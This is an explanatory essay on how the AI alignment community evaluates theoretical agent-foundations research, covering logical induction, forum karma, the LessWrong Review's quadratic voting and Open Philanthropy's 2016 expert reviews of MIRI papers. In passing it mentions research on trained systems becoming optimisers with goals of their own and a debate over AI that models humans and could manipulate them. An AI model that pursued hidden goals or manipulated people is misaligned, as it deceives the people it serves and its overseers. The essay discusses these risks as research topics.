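# How the alignment community reviews its own theoretical research: forum votes, surveys, public critiques and the return to peer review

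## Why theoretical alignment research is hard to judge

AI alignment studies how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people want, including systems more capable than the people in charge of them. Much of the work is experimental. Researchers train a model, or probe an existing one, and report what happened. A smaller body of work is theoretical, and much of that is called agent foundations, the mathematical and conceptual study of what an agent is and how an ideal one would reason, decide and model itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, produced a good deal of this research in the 2010s.

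Alignment theorists have mostly posted their results on internet forums instead of sending them to journals. Their work has therefore seldom gone through peer review, in which an editor asks a few specialists to assess a paper and then accepts or rejects it. The community has instead tried yearly votes, volunteer referees, surveys of who is working on what, and long arguments in comment sections. How well these methods work depends on what a reviewer of theoretical research is supposed to find out.

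### An agent inside the world it reasons about

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the central problem with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees a screen and presses buttons, and he can hold the entire game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing. Nothing in the game refers to him, so he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence. She is smaller than that world and made of the same stuff, and her decisions are among the facts in it.

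Most theories of rational action describe an agent that, like Alexei, is outside its environment. The best known is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to simpler programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer program can carry out AIXI's calculation, so none of the environments it considers can contain AIXI.

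This approach fails for Emmy because a complete model of her world would have to include a complete model of herself, which alone would be as big as she is. Bayesian reasoning starts with a list of possible worlds and rules out those that conflict with observations, but Emmy cannot store even one accurate entry. Self-reference adds a problem that more memory would not solve. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to mapping an unfinished road when the construction crew will read the map and build the road to prove the map wrong.

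Logical uncertainty is doubt about the consequences of things one already knows. For example, someone who knew the exact laws of physics and the starting state of the universe still could not work out most of what they imply. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for this kind of doubt. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, that fact follows logically from any true statement, including 1+1=2, so the laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2, even before doing any calculation.

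### One theorem and what it leaves open

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) offered a partial solution that treats beliefs as prices. Each mathematical sentence φ has a share that pays one dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is the reasoner's probability for φ on that day. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction proves one theorem after another. Traders buy and sell at the posted prices, using any strategy that a computer can generate in polynomial time, which roughly means fast. A trader exploits the market if, across all the assignments of truth values that deduction has not yet excluded, its possible losses stay bounded while its possible gains grow without limit. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit its prices.

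The main theorem states that a computable logical inductor exists, and the proof builds one from two parts. The first part combines all the fast traders into a single firm. It caps each trader's losses at a budget of b dollars and gives the k-th trader with that budget a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, so the firm can never lose more than two dollars. If any trader could exploit the prices, the firm could too. The second part sets the prices. On day n, it searches for prices at which the firm's planned trades earn at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. The firm's total winnings therefore stay below one dollar, so neither the firm nor any trader in it can exploit the market.

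*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains intuitively why a logical inductor's prices must come to reflect any pattern in mathematics that a fast method can detect. If they didn't, a trader who knew the pattern would get rich. If no fast method can predict the distant digits of pi, a logical inductor learns to give each possible value of a digit a probability of about 10%.

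A reviewer of a result like this can ask whether the proof is correct, whether the definition is the right one, whether the result bears on real AI systems, and whether the programme behind it is worth funding.

A trained reader can check whether the argument is correct, because Garrabrant and colleagues wrote it out in full and it can be followed line by line. Software is also making this kind of checking easier. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) reports that Duclaux and colleagues have used the proof checker Lean to verify a related piece of agent theory, about programs that read each other's source code and cooperate once they can prove that the other will. But Levine also describes how a valid formal proof can establish something weaker than the mathematician meant, and proof checking cannot fix this.

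It is harder to judge whether "no fast trader gets rich" is the right definition of good reasoning. Garrabrant and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a satisfactory solution. They therefore collected properties that earlier writers had wanted from a good reasoner, some dating back to 1950, and showed that many follow from their criterion. They claim only that it "captures a portion of what it means to do good reasoning". These results are reasonable evidence for the definition, but they are less conclusive than a proof, and someone else can always propose a different definition.

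*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) did roughly that. It sets a standard for agents that choose between options, such as a sure payment of 0.6 and a payment equal to a binary digit of pi too remote to compute. The agent must not, on average and in the long run, expect more reward than it gets. It must also keep testing any fast strategy whose predicted reward keeps exceeding what the agent expects, and it may keep rejecting that strategy only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the predictions. The two criteria are not strictly rivals, since one is for assigning probabilities to sentences and the other is for choosing actions. Still, no theorem will decide which of them better captures rationality under limited computing power.

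Definitions also make theoretical work outside MIRI's circle hard to judge. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that can handle a sufficiently varied set of simple goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. The proof relies on a particular definition of a general agent and on environments that the agent can observe completely. Applying the result also requires knowing what a world model is, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the meaning of that term "surprisingly ambiguous", with uses ranging from video generators to learned simulators.

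The argument that logical induction is relevant to real systems is weaker than the argument that its proof is correct. Its inventors acknowledged this, calling their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm wastes computing power and makes no decisions, and its guarantees concern the long run. The inventors also proved that no algorithm can predict how long a logical inductor will take to become confident of each provable sentence. If one could, it would also provide a way to decide which sentences are provable, which is impossible for any algorithm.

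Demski and Garrabrant answer the complaint about practicality with an imagined exchange. A programmer objects that nobody would ever run a theorist's abstract model, and the theorist replies that the point is to understand something that will also turn up in programs people do run. The reply is fair, and computer science has plenty of precedents for it. But Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that sometimes the feature that makes a model impossible to run also makes it too unlike the thing it was meant to explain. They think AIXI has this fault as a model of embedded agents. A referee who knows only the mathematics has no special authority to judge whether logical induction shares it. Levine suggests that logical induction could explain how an agent might hold graded confidence about what an unfamiliar program will do, but that suggestion is not a demonstration on a working system.

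Funders have other things to consider, because they pay for a research agenda, which is a stated programme of problems, methods and reasons why solving the problems would help. When the grant-maker Open Philanthropy explained a 2016 grant to MIRI, its reasons included the chance that the research had more potential than it seemed to have, that traditional funders were unlikely to support it, and the hope of drawing more technical people into the field. Someone could accept these reasons while doubting the definitions, or admire the theorem but reject the reasons and prefer to spend the money elsewhere.

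One researcher, commenting on *Review AI Alignment posts*, a LessWrong post that asked readers to help work out a review process for the field, said that often nobody disputes the technical claims in alignment work, but people disagree sharply about whether the work makes any progress on alignment.

### What referees do, and why theorists went without them

In ordinary peer review, an editor sends a manuscript to a few specialists, usually anonymous, who recommend that the journal accept it, reject it or ask for changes. Nobody can read everything, so this helps readers choose what to read. It also corrects errors and unclear passages before publication. Readers from other disciplines, or civil servants, learn that independent experts have looked at the work. Researchers also get credit for passing review, which universities use in hiring and promotion.

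Academic referees spend most of their effort on details. The researcher quoted above described their usual judgement of importance as little more than a check that the paper tries to make progress on a problem academia already considers important and does not just repeat what others have said. That shortcut works only where a discipline has agreed on its important problems, which alignment has not. The post calls the field "quite preparadigmatic", meaning that it lacks an agreed framework, and gives this as a reason why shared standards of quality are hard to create. Referees at a journal from a neighbouring discipline could therefore probably have told MIRI whether a proof was sound, but would have been much less able to judge whether the definition was the right one for alignment.

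Another commenter in the same thread listed more mundane obstacles. Existing venues are slow, and four months counts as a good turnaround. Few of their reviewers know alignment, so their reports complain about side issues, and the reviewers often put in little effort. Many alignment researchers never learned to write the kind of paper that machine learning conferences accept, and a bad first experience puts them off. The commenter disagreed that informal feedback from colleagues makes up for this. Criticism from people who think differently is unpleasant and takes work to use, so authors will probably seek too little of it.

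The planners of *Alignment*, a peer-reviewed journal for the field announced in 2026, similarly argue that machine learning conferences favour short-term capability gains over conceptual understanding and rely on rushed reviewers. They say workshops filter submissions poorly and do not offer formal publication that would help a researcher's career.

Authors outside universities also had less to gain from journals, since nonprofits do not award tenure. In *Is the logical induction result going to be published/presented at a conference?*, an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, a questioner pressed MIRI on its standing with academics. MIRI replied that the logical induction paper was on its way to journals and that it planned to publish more in leading venues. It also saw an advantage in working outside academia and industry, because it could choose its own priorities. Alignment researchers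 never avoided academic venues entirely. Oesterheld and colleagues, for example, published their theory in the proceedings of a 2023 academic conference on rationality and knowledge.

### LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and karma

Most of the work appeared on two linked websites. LessWrong is an open discussion site that began with a focus on human rationality and has long hosted arguments about AI. The Alignment Forum is a companion site with restricted membership, built by the same team. According to the EA Forum's history, the Alignment Forum officially opened on 29 October 2018 and replaced an Agent Foundations Forum that dated from about 2015.

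The builders of the AI Alignment Forum wrote in their launch announcement that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal, but that an online forum could now provide "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". They had also asked people invited to the test version what they wanted to read. Among the 34 who answered, theoretical work of the sort MIRI produced, such as agent foundations, scored highest at 4.4 out of 5, just ahead of machine learning research at 4.2.

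At launch the AI Alignment Forum had between 50 and 100 members, who could post directly and promote other people's posts from LessWrong. Everything on the forum also appears on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can comment. Since August 2021 non-members have been able to submit work, and they receive a decision within three days, with at least a one-sentence explanation if the work is rejected. The forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* says that working on alignment professionally is not enough for membership, which usually comes only after several existing members are excited by someone's work. This resembles editorial selection, but it vets authors more closely than papers, since members can publish anything without review.

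After publication, readers rate posts by voting. The running total of votes on a post or a user is called karma, and votes from respected users, those with more karma, count for more. LessWrong shows a main score that combines votes from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and a second score specific to the Alignment Forum. The FAQ describes this "distributed rating of quality" as peer review, and it lists "Embedded Agents", the opening part of Demski and Garrabrant's series, among the top-voted posts.

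Compared with peer review, karma provides quick filtering and credit, at least within the community. It certifies little to outsiders, and errors are corrected only if someone writes a comment. The planners of the *Alignment* journal complain that deep expert review on forums often reaches only the most popular work. A vote also combines questions that a referee would answer separately into one number. Someone may vote for a post on logical induction because they checked the proof, like the definition, or want MIRI to continue its work, and the total is the same in each case.

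The community has added slower, more deliberate forms of review alongside karma. In the annual LessWrong Review, users nominate, review and vote on posts that are at least a year old. In *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, Shimi, Collman and Perret acted as referees to find out what peer review for alignment would look like. Agenda surveys describe and compare many research agendas in one document, and some also give verdicts. In critique threads, a researcher examines a result or an agenda in a public post, and defenders of the work reply in the comments.

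## The first LessWrong Reviews, 2019 to 2022

In November 2019, the team that runs LessWrong asked users to review the posts of 2018 and judge which had held up. The announcement, *The LessWrong 2018 Review*, criticised the site's existing rewards, and its criticism fits theoretical research well. It argued that rigorous posts often attract few comments because they leave less to criticise and take more expertise to criticise or extend, while comments and karma push authors towards posts that are "clickbaity and controversial". It added that most readers forget a post once it drops off the front page.

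Oliver Habryka, a member of the team, had earlier cited physics as a model. Physicists publish new ideas in journals, the important and true ones end up in textbooks, and the next generation starts from the textbooks. LessWrong had concentrated on the first stage, proposing and debating ideas. With the Review, the team wanted to give authors better long-term feedback and rewards, and to publish a book of the year's best posts. It also wanted everyone to know what the community thought of disputed claims, which karma scores alone did not show.

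The team did not set out to copy peer review, and its announcement mentions complaints that refereeing is thankless, uneven in quality and political. Team members disagreed about whether to trust a crowd or a few good judges. They were most confident about waiting to review posts, because a new post often feels exciting, but a year later people can ask whether they have actually used it.

The process had three phases. In late November, users with at least 1,000 karma nominated posts and explained how each had been useful to them. Through December, users wrote reviews, public comments assessing the nominated posts. The team suggested that reviewers consider whether the post was sound, how it connected to other work and what research should follow. Authors could withdraw their posts, and the team encouraged those who stayed in to answer their reviewers and revise. In January, users with at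 least 1,000 karma voted on every post with at least one review. The team offered $2,000 in prizes for authors and up to $2,000 for reviewers, and it kept the final say over what went into the book.

Nobody assigned the reviewers, so a technical post got a specialist's assessment only if a specialist volunteered.

### What a vote cost

The team first planned to have voters rate each post from 1 to 10, and mentioned asking separately which posts were useful and which were "epistemically sound". By January it had settled on a single vote per post, using a form of quadratic voting. Each voter had 500 points. A vote of strength n, for or against, used n(n+1)/2 points, so each added unit of strength took one more point than the last. The budget was enough for fifty votes of strength 4 (10 points each), eleven of strength 9 (45 points each), or one of strength 31.

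Each extra unit of strength on a post takes more points than the last, so the tenth unit on one post takes as many points as the first unit on ten others. Voters therefore do best by spreading their points, and someone who cares twice as much about one post as another should give it roughly twice the strength. If every unit had taken the same number of points, a voter who wanted the greatest effect would have put them all on one favourite. Because voters spread their points, the totals reflect how strongly people feel as well as how many of them there are. In a discussion of *the 2020 review*, however, one organiser expected much the same results from a simple choice between strengths of 1, 4 and 9, and was not sure that quadratic voting was much better than averaging.

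The points system also rewarded a trick that few voters noticed. Only the differences between posts affect the ranking, so a voter who lowers every vote by one leaves the order unchanged and may save points. Suppose a voter gives strength 10 to five of 50 posts and nothing to the rest. That takes 5 × 55 = 275 points. Giving those five posts 9 and the other 45 posts −1 has the same effect on the ranking but takes 5 × 45 + 45 × 1 = 270 points. Reducing a positive vote from n to n−1 saves n points, while lowering a neutral vote to −1 uses one. On a ballot without negative votes, the trick therefore saves points whenever the positive strengths add up to more than the number of neutral posts. The version of a ballot that uses the fewest points tends to have an average vote close to zero.

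In a comment on *2018 Review*, the team's report on the results, the person who came up with this example calculated a bigger saving, from 500 points to 450, by assuming that a vote of strength n uses n² points. The Review actually used n(n+1)/2, which makes the saving small. But in the first year, a programming error gave voters one free unit of strength on every negative vote. The formula produces this error if a program enters a vote of −4 as −4 instead of 4, because the result is 6 points, the same as for a vote of strength 3. A vote of −1 then uses no points, and the voter in the example would spend 225 points instead of 275. The team found 18 people whose ballots went over budget when the points were counted correctly, and it weakened each of their negative votes by one unit. A few posts moved by one place, and a smaller number by two or three.

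Most people did not vote this way. About 71% of votes were neutral, and positive votes outnumbered negative ones by 4.8 to 1. Authors had the strongest incentive to do it, since they could not vote for their own posts but could vote down everyone else's. One voter admitted to subtracting two from every vote, but doubted that anyone else had. Some commenters wanted the software to shift each ballot automatically so that its average was zero. A member of the team was reluctant, because a positive vote would then no longer simply mean that the voter had liked the post.

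### "Embedded Agents" comes first

Fifty-nine of the 430 eligible voters voted on the posts of 2018. They had 75 posts to consider, and 39 users had written a total of 120 reviews. "Embedded Agents", the opening of Demski and Garrabrant's series, came first. "The Rocket Alignment Problem", in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, defends the institute's basic research through an analogy with rocketry, came second.

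Twenty of the posts were about AI, and Demski or Garrabrant wrote four of the top ten. These were "Embedded Agents", Demski's "Toward a New Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation", Garrabrant's "Robustness to Scale" and Demski's "An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated", which was the only post on the ballot to receive no negative votes. Rohin Shah's "Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior", which disputes a common inference about ideal agents, also made the overall top 15.

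Voters in the first Review were not hostile to foundational work, but the successful posts were mostly ones that a patient non-specialist could follow. "Embedded Agents" and "An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated" are both hand-drawn explainers, and "The Rocket Alignment Problem" is a dialogue. Their success is good evidence that readers valued explanations of agency research, but much weaker evidence that the underlying mathematics was right or useful, because hardly anyone needed to check it to vote.

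One reader asked whether members of the Alignment Forum would have picked the same AI posts, and the team published a separate ranking based only on Forum users' votes. An accompanying comment highlighted that "Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?" rose relative to the other alignment posts and entered the overall top ten. The post is about whether the smallest circuit that performs some task could contain a part pursuing aims of its own, a precise technical problem whose importance is hard to see without some background. A single post is weak evidence, but its rise is what one would expect if general readers undervalue technical questions.

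### Noise, karma and reputation

The median post received votes from only 17 people, so a few voters could change its rank. The team estimated that two or three people casting moderately strong votes could change a post's total by 10 to 15 points, which would move it around ten places. The team trusted the ranking to within about ten places and thought the posts at the very top were secure.

For the first half of the voting period, the team had also mistakenly listed posts on the ballot by number of nominations, fewest first, instead of shuffling them. The 15 or so posts at the top of the page drew 15–30% more voters than the rest. The team thought the effect on the results was probably small. It also threw out one ballot that used 10,000 points, because scaling the votes down to 500 points would have reduced most of them to zero.

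One voter used 465 of their 500 points on a single vote of −30 against "Realism about rationality", Richard Ngo's essay doubting that rationality has a neat mathematical theory. No other post on the ballot questioned the value of agency theory as directly. The team estimated that a vote of that size moves a post 20 to 30 places in a field of 75. Some readers wondered whether the software was responsible. Voters could choose a label such as "No" instead of a number, and the software then scaled up the votes of people who had not used many points. But the team had capped the scaling so that a lone "No", which started at 4 points, could grow to 24 at most, enough for a vote of strength 6. The voter therefore almost certainly chose −30 deliberately. Quadratic voting is supposed to make such large votes rare, and it did, with 99.4% of votes falling between −10 and 16.

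The Review would have been pointless if it had merely reproduced the karma scores. Using the team's spreadsheet, one reader calculated a correlation of 0.355 between a post's karma and its total in the Review, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Without one extreme case, the correlation was 0.425. Using a post's rank instead of its total gave 0.46. A year later, in *2019 Review*, the next report on results, Habryka wrote that the team had seen "little correlation" in either year, and called this an important check on whether the Review was worth the effort.

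Most people would call the 2018 correlations moderate, so "little" understates them. Still, squaring them suggests that karma accounts for only about 13–21% of the variation in the results, so the Review plainly did more than repeat the karma scores. This doesn't show that the Review improved on karma, because noise in the votes would also weaken the correlation, and random ballots would have brought it close to zero. Karma may also have affected which posts reached the ballot, because the team gave users a list of all 2018 posts sorted by karma. If low-karma posts were less likely to be nominated, the correlation among posts on the ballot would understate karma's influence on the whole process.

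Readers suggested that Review votes partly matched karma because people had probably read the high-karma posts more often, and because whatever made them upvote a post could make them vote for it again. The relationship seemed to fade above about 150 karma. One commenter saw this as weak evidence that very popular posts collect extra upvotes just for being popular, in which case the Review was correcting a real fault. A member of the team noted that until June 2018 every karma vote had counted at the user's full strength, which might also have inflated the scores of the most popular posts.

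The extreme case was "Affordance Widths", a short post about how much leeway different people get in social situations, with a final score of −140. A member of the team thought its model was basically true, though not good enough for the book, and could imagine it getting a negative score on its merits. But they doubted it would have scored −140 if voters had not known who wrote it. The author was unpopular, and people apparently did not want that name in a book representing the community.

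The same person worried that this had happened less visibly elsewhere, and that voters had been ranking posts by prestige instead of truth and usefulness. In their view, telling voters to consider only truth would not have helped much, since everybody knew that the results would confer prestige. They suggested replacing the ranking with a questionnaire on whether voters had thought about a post's ideas in the past year, whether the ideas seemed important, and what voters thought of the reasoning. A separate question would cover whether the post belonged in a public book or in a journal for insiders. This would have restored a distinction between usefulness and soundness that the team had originally planned to make.

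### The 2019 Review and the missing advocates

For the posts of 2019, the team opened nominations and voting to everyone who had registered before that year. According to *The LessWrong 2019 Review*, a post now needed two nominations before anyone could review it, and the team would count the votes of users with at least 1,000 karma separately. Habryka was pleased that the number of voters rose from 59 to 88. Among users with at least 1,000 karma, the only ones allowed to vote the first time, it rose only from 59 to 61, while the ballot grew from 75 posts to 116.

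Alignment posts took the top three places among high-karma voters. Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like" came first, and the introduction to "Risks from Learned Optimization", which Garrabrant co-wrote, came second. The introduction concerns trained systems that turn out to be optimisers with goals of their own. Demski's "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", a short story about a machine that makes predictions, came third, and his "Selection vs Control", an essay distinguishing two things people mean by optimisation, came eleventh. The gap between Demski's two pieces is within the margin of error that the team had given for the previous year, so it doesn't establish that voters preferred the fiction.

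The most interesting disagreement was over "Thoughts on Human Models", a much lower-ranked post that Garrabrant also co-wrote. It points out that most plans for safe AI depend on systems that model humans very well, and argues that this could be dangerous. A colleague of Garrabrant's, commenting on the results, called it one of the roughly five most important LessWrong posts of the past five years for people in AI safety to discuss. Garrabrant was sad about the result but not surprised, because he had promoted the idea at conferences for a few years without much success. He suspected that people lost interest because the post offered no alternative. He sketched one that he admitted was unrealistic, in which an AI that knows nothing about people helps turn Jupiter into a computer.

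Another reader said it would have helped if the post's admirers had written comments like this during the review phase, because voters would have known how highly some people rated the post, and those who disagreed might have replied. The colleague agreed, but said they had been short of time, had felt it would be "uncouth" to praise a post without detailed reasons, and had thought the opinion of someone who was not an alignment researcher should count for little. The people who valued the post most had not made their case for it, though somebody must have reviewed it, since it could not have reached the ballot otherwise.

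The debate they had wanted then took place under the results. A sceptical commenter went through the post's arguments one at a time. The post had warned, for example, that someone might use threats to manipulate an AI that understood human values. The commenter replied that threats against an AI can harm us only if it shares our values, but that having such an AI is still clearly better than having one that doesn't. The commenter accepted the point about AI manipulating people, but thought most of the other risks were small compared with failing at alignment altogether, and wished that posts like this would make "a full case for expected impact".

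Garrabrant reread the post and decided it had probably failed to convey his real reason. He thought it would be very hard to separate safe reasoning about humans from dangerous reasoning about them. He thought it might be much easier to recognise when a system was thinking only about something like transistors, and that such thinking might be enough to get humanity through the danger. The sceptic was happy to keep AI away from tasks that reward manipulation, such as marketing, but thought a system trained with human feedback to design transistors would mostly learn about transistors. By then the two were arguing about how strongly different kinds of training encourage a system to learn to predict people, and they agreed to continue in a moderated discussion.

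The exchange showed that the post's published arguments were not the ones its author found most convincing, and it identified a narrower question on which the two sides differed. A good referee might have achieved the same. The exchange came too late to affect the vote. Earlier reviews might not have raised the post's rank, since the sceptic's objections were substantial and other voters may have shared them. The colleague said they would have minded a low rank much less if the community had argued about the idea before rejecting it.

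Several people in the same thread said they had avoided voting on alignment posts because they did not feel able to judge them. One suggested averaging the votes on each post instead of adding them up, so that an abstention would not count as a zero. Another commenter found in the data that AI posts had received about as many non-zero votes as other posts, and that ranking by average gave almost the same order. Abstentions are therefore unlikely to explain the low ranking of "Thoughts on Human Models". Another commenter suspected that most readers could not follow the AI posts. If so, some of the votes on those posts presumably came from people who had not understood them, since the posts received about as many votes as others.

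### A divided electorate in the 2020 Review

The third Review, which finished in early 2022, had more than twice as many voters as the previous year's. According to *Voting Results for the 2020 Review*, users nominated 400 posts, 121 of those received a review and went to the final vote, and 211 people cast 2,877 votes. Each voter covered an average of 14 posts, so each finalist received only about 24 votes on average.

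This time, different groups of voters chose different winners. Among all voters, microCOVID, a tool for estimating the risk of catching COVID-19 from everyday activities, won by a wide margin. Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines came first among users with at least 1,000 karma and, by a wide margin, among Alignment Forum users. The organisers had asked people to vote for posts that made a significant intellectual contribution, and it is hard to compare the contributions of a useful calculator and a long forecasting report. Apart from first place, the organisers saw little difference between all voters and the high-karma group in which posts made the top ten.

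The highest-ranked agency post they mentioned was Alex Flint's "The ground of optimization", which tries to define optimisation precisely and tests the definition on many examples. It came tenth or eleventh depending on whose votes were counted, swapping places with a post about social signalling. Demski's game theory post "Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems" finished outside the top 15. One of the organisers still gave $100 in its honour, partly because it had vividly shown them how a formal argument can carry through several layers of abstraction.

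More technical work also earned a place among the winners. *reviewWinnerCategories.ts*, a file listing the posts that LessWrong counts as Review winners, includes three pieces from 2020 that deal directly with the problems of embedded agents:

- Garrabrant's "Introduction to Cartesian Frames" describes ways of drawing the line between an agent and its environment.
- Demski's "An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions" argues that an agent's preferences should apply to events it can perceive, and need not refer to the basic building blocks of the universe.
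- "Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence" opens a mathematical theory of how to reason when the true world is not among the possibilities one can consider.

"Thoughts on Human Models" does not appear among the file's AI posts. Two of the three pieces above are introductions to longer and harder sequences. This is partly because users vote on individual posts, and someone who admires a whole sequence will naturally vote for its first part. It also means that a body of mathematics could win recognition through its most readable instalment. In *2020 Review Article*, a survey of the nominated posts, the LessWrong user Vaniver remarked on how much alignment research there was that year, but allowed that people interested in alignment might have been more likely to vote.

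Karma still had some influence on what voters saw. In a discussion of *2020 review final voting*, a member of the team explained that one sorting option put posts a user had not yet voted on at the top, starting with those the user had previously given karma. This was a sensible way to remind people what they had read, but it may also have steered some voters back towards posts they had noticed at publication, since a post's position on the page had affected how many people voted on it in the first Review.

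The written reviews were closer to refereeing than the votes were. During the discussion phase of the 2020 Review, the organisers awarded prizes in several rounds so that reviewers would learn early what the organisers wanted. They gave $200 to Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, for a review of "The ground of optimization". They gave $100 to John Wentworth for reviewing his own post, "The Pointers Problem", which argues that people's values depend on things in their model of the world that they cannot observe directly.

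Some of these reviews were structured like referee reports. One, collected in *Reviews 2020* on the Alignment Forum, discusses "The Solomonoff Prior is Malign", a post about the preference for simple programs that AIXI relies on. The reviewer recommended the post to researchers as a fairly good summary of the argument, then focused on what they saw as its main oversight, which was to treat this preference as a distorted picture of reality. Such criticism could be useful to an author, but voters did not have to read it before voting, and the vote totals don't show how many did.

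## Attempts at expert refereeing, 2016 to 2023

While deciding on its 2016 grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy commissioned detailed reviews of individual papers from academic computer scientists, and it later published most of what they wrote. This was much closer to academic refereeing than the LessWrong Review, which began three years later and in which voters could rank a post without checking any of it.

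### The 2016 reviews of MIRI's papers

MIRI put forward five results from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, partly to see what an extra researcher might contribute. Open Philanthropy also wanted to avoid older work that might have involved Paul Christiano, one of its technical advisers. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student were the outside reviewers, on condition of anonymity. Christiano and three other advisers, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, shared the internal reviewing, and two of them read each of the four results that had been written up.

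The two groups answered different questions. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, by MIRI's executive director (Soares, 2016), reproduces the email in which the funder explained the division. The outside reviewers would judge whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and whether they improved understanding of how to reason with limited powers of deduction. The advisers would judge how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda, setting aside the agenda's merits, and to what extent further work of the same kind would help with the risks from AI.

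The most successful paper, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, concerns a program that will install a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. The new version will have to check proofs about its own successor, so the program must trust a reasoner much like itself. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent logical system powerful enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, which seems to make such trust impossible. Fallenstein and Kumar's answer is a series of levels, each of which assumes the existence of one more inaccessible cardinal (a kind of enormous set) than the level below it. A program on one level can then accept as true whatever a successor on the next level down proves. The designer can choose any number of levels, but each new version uses one up.

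Fallenstein and Kumar also wrote software that carries out the method. The outside reviewer, whose report appears in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer called the results "an important milestone" but pointed out that nobody had yet tried the method on an actual self-updating program.

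The advisers were less enthusiastic. One thought the paper about as promising as other safety research they had seen, but doubted that practical AI systems would run into this problem. The other said it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but still rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research. They expected future AI systems to rely mainly on rules of thumb instead of proving theorems. They thought theorem-proving AI, if it came at all, would probably take much longer to arrive, and that there would probably be easier ways around the difficulty.

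The next paper, "Inductive Coherence" by Garrabrant and three colleagues, gives a way to assign probabilities to mathematical sentences so that, as the calculation goes on, the probabilities come to respect the logical relations between the sentences. One outside reviewer found the paper clear and the theorems apparently correct, but saw no reason to think these were the right properties to want. The algorithm was also extraordinarily slow. The reviewer suspected that no algorithm could determine how close a provisional probability was to its final value, in which case someone who had to act soon would not know how far to trust it. The other outside reviewer was "not extremely impressed", but called the importance of the result largely a subjective question.

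The adviser who reviewed "Inductive Coherence" raised an objection more specific to safety, arguing that a system that misses a mathematical pattern can still be safe if it expresses its uncertainty. But a system could meet the paper's criterion while being certain of something it had not proved, as long as it would correct itself given more computing time. Soares replied that MIRI was using simple mathematical models to fill basic gaps in the understanding of good reasoning, not aiming for perfection. On speed, he counted an algorithm that a computer could run in principle as progress, because no computer can run the existing ideal methods.

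### What the referees caught and missed

A third paper, by Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor, deals with a forecaster who learns the result of each prediction only after a delay, where the delays can grow without limit. This setup models predicting computations that take longer and longer to finish. One outside reviewer found several problems in the main proof, including a step that treated a random quantity as fixed. The reviewer thought the proof could probably be repaired with considerable effort.

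Soares had predicted that nobody would find serious technical flaws, but he conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and Taylor published clarifications. Votes would probably not have uncovered this problem, since finding it took someone who knew the subject and was willing to check the proof line by line.

The same reviewer asked why the paper did not use a standard method that gives more weight to forecasters with better records. Soares answered that the paper already contained an example in which that method fails. In the example, outcomes come in longer and longer batches, and every outcome in a batch copies a single coin flip. The forecaster learns nothing about a batch until it ends. After a long batch of heads, the standard method gives the most weight to whoever always predicts heads, even though the next batch depends on a new flip.

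The two outside reviewers of this paper disagreed about its novelty and difficulty, which academic referees are supposed to judge best. One had never heard of any other work on unbounded delays, while the other cited earlier results that already allowed them. One thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two, but the other thought a junior professor or postdoctoral researcher would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write up a correct argument. Each paper had only one or two outside reviewers, so a different choice of reviewer could easily have changed the verdict.

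After considering all the reviews, Open Philanthropy judged the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", except for Fallenstein and Kumar's paper and an unfinished draft by Vanessa Kosoy, on which reviewers disagreed. It compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers generally did not think that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial for reducing the risks from AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

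None of the outside reviewers saw the logical induction result. MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, heard it presented and reviewed it. MIRI (2016) said in its statement on the grant that the papers on coherence and delayed feedback had led directly to this more important result. The first paper showed how to respect logical relations, and the second showed how to learn from patterns, such as the frequencies of the digits of pi. The simplest methods for each did not work together, and attempts to reconcile them led to logical induction.

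Soares had thought of the two papers as a single result, but reviewers assessed them separately. He later called them a poor choice for outside review and blamed an honest misunderstanding. The adviser who reviewed "Inductive Coherence" saw some promise in the work, but only with the help of a MIRI blog post. After reading it, the adviser thought the tension between the two ideas might be more interesting than the paper, and could imagine something exciting coming of it.

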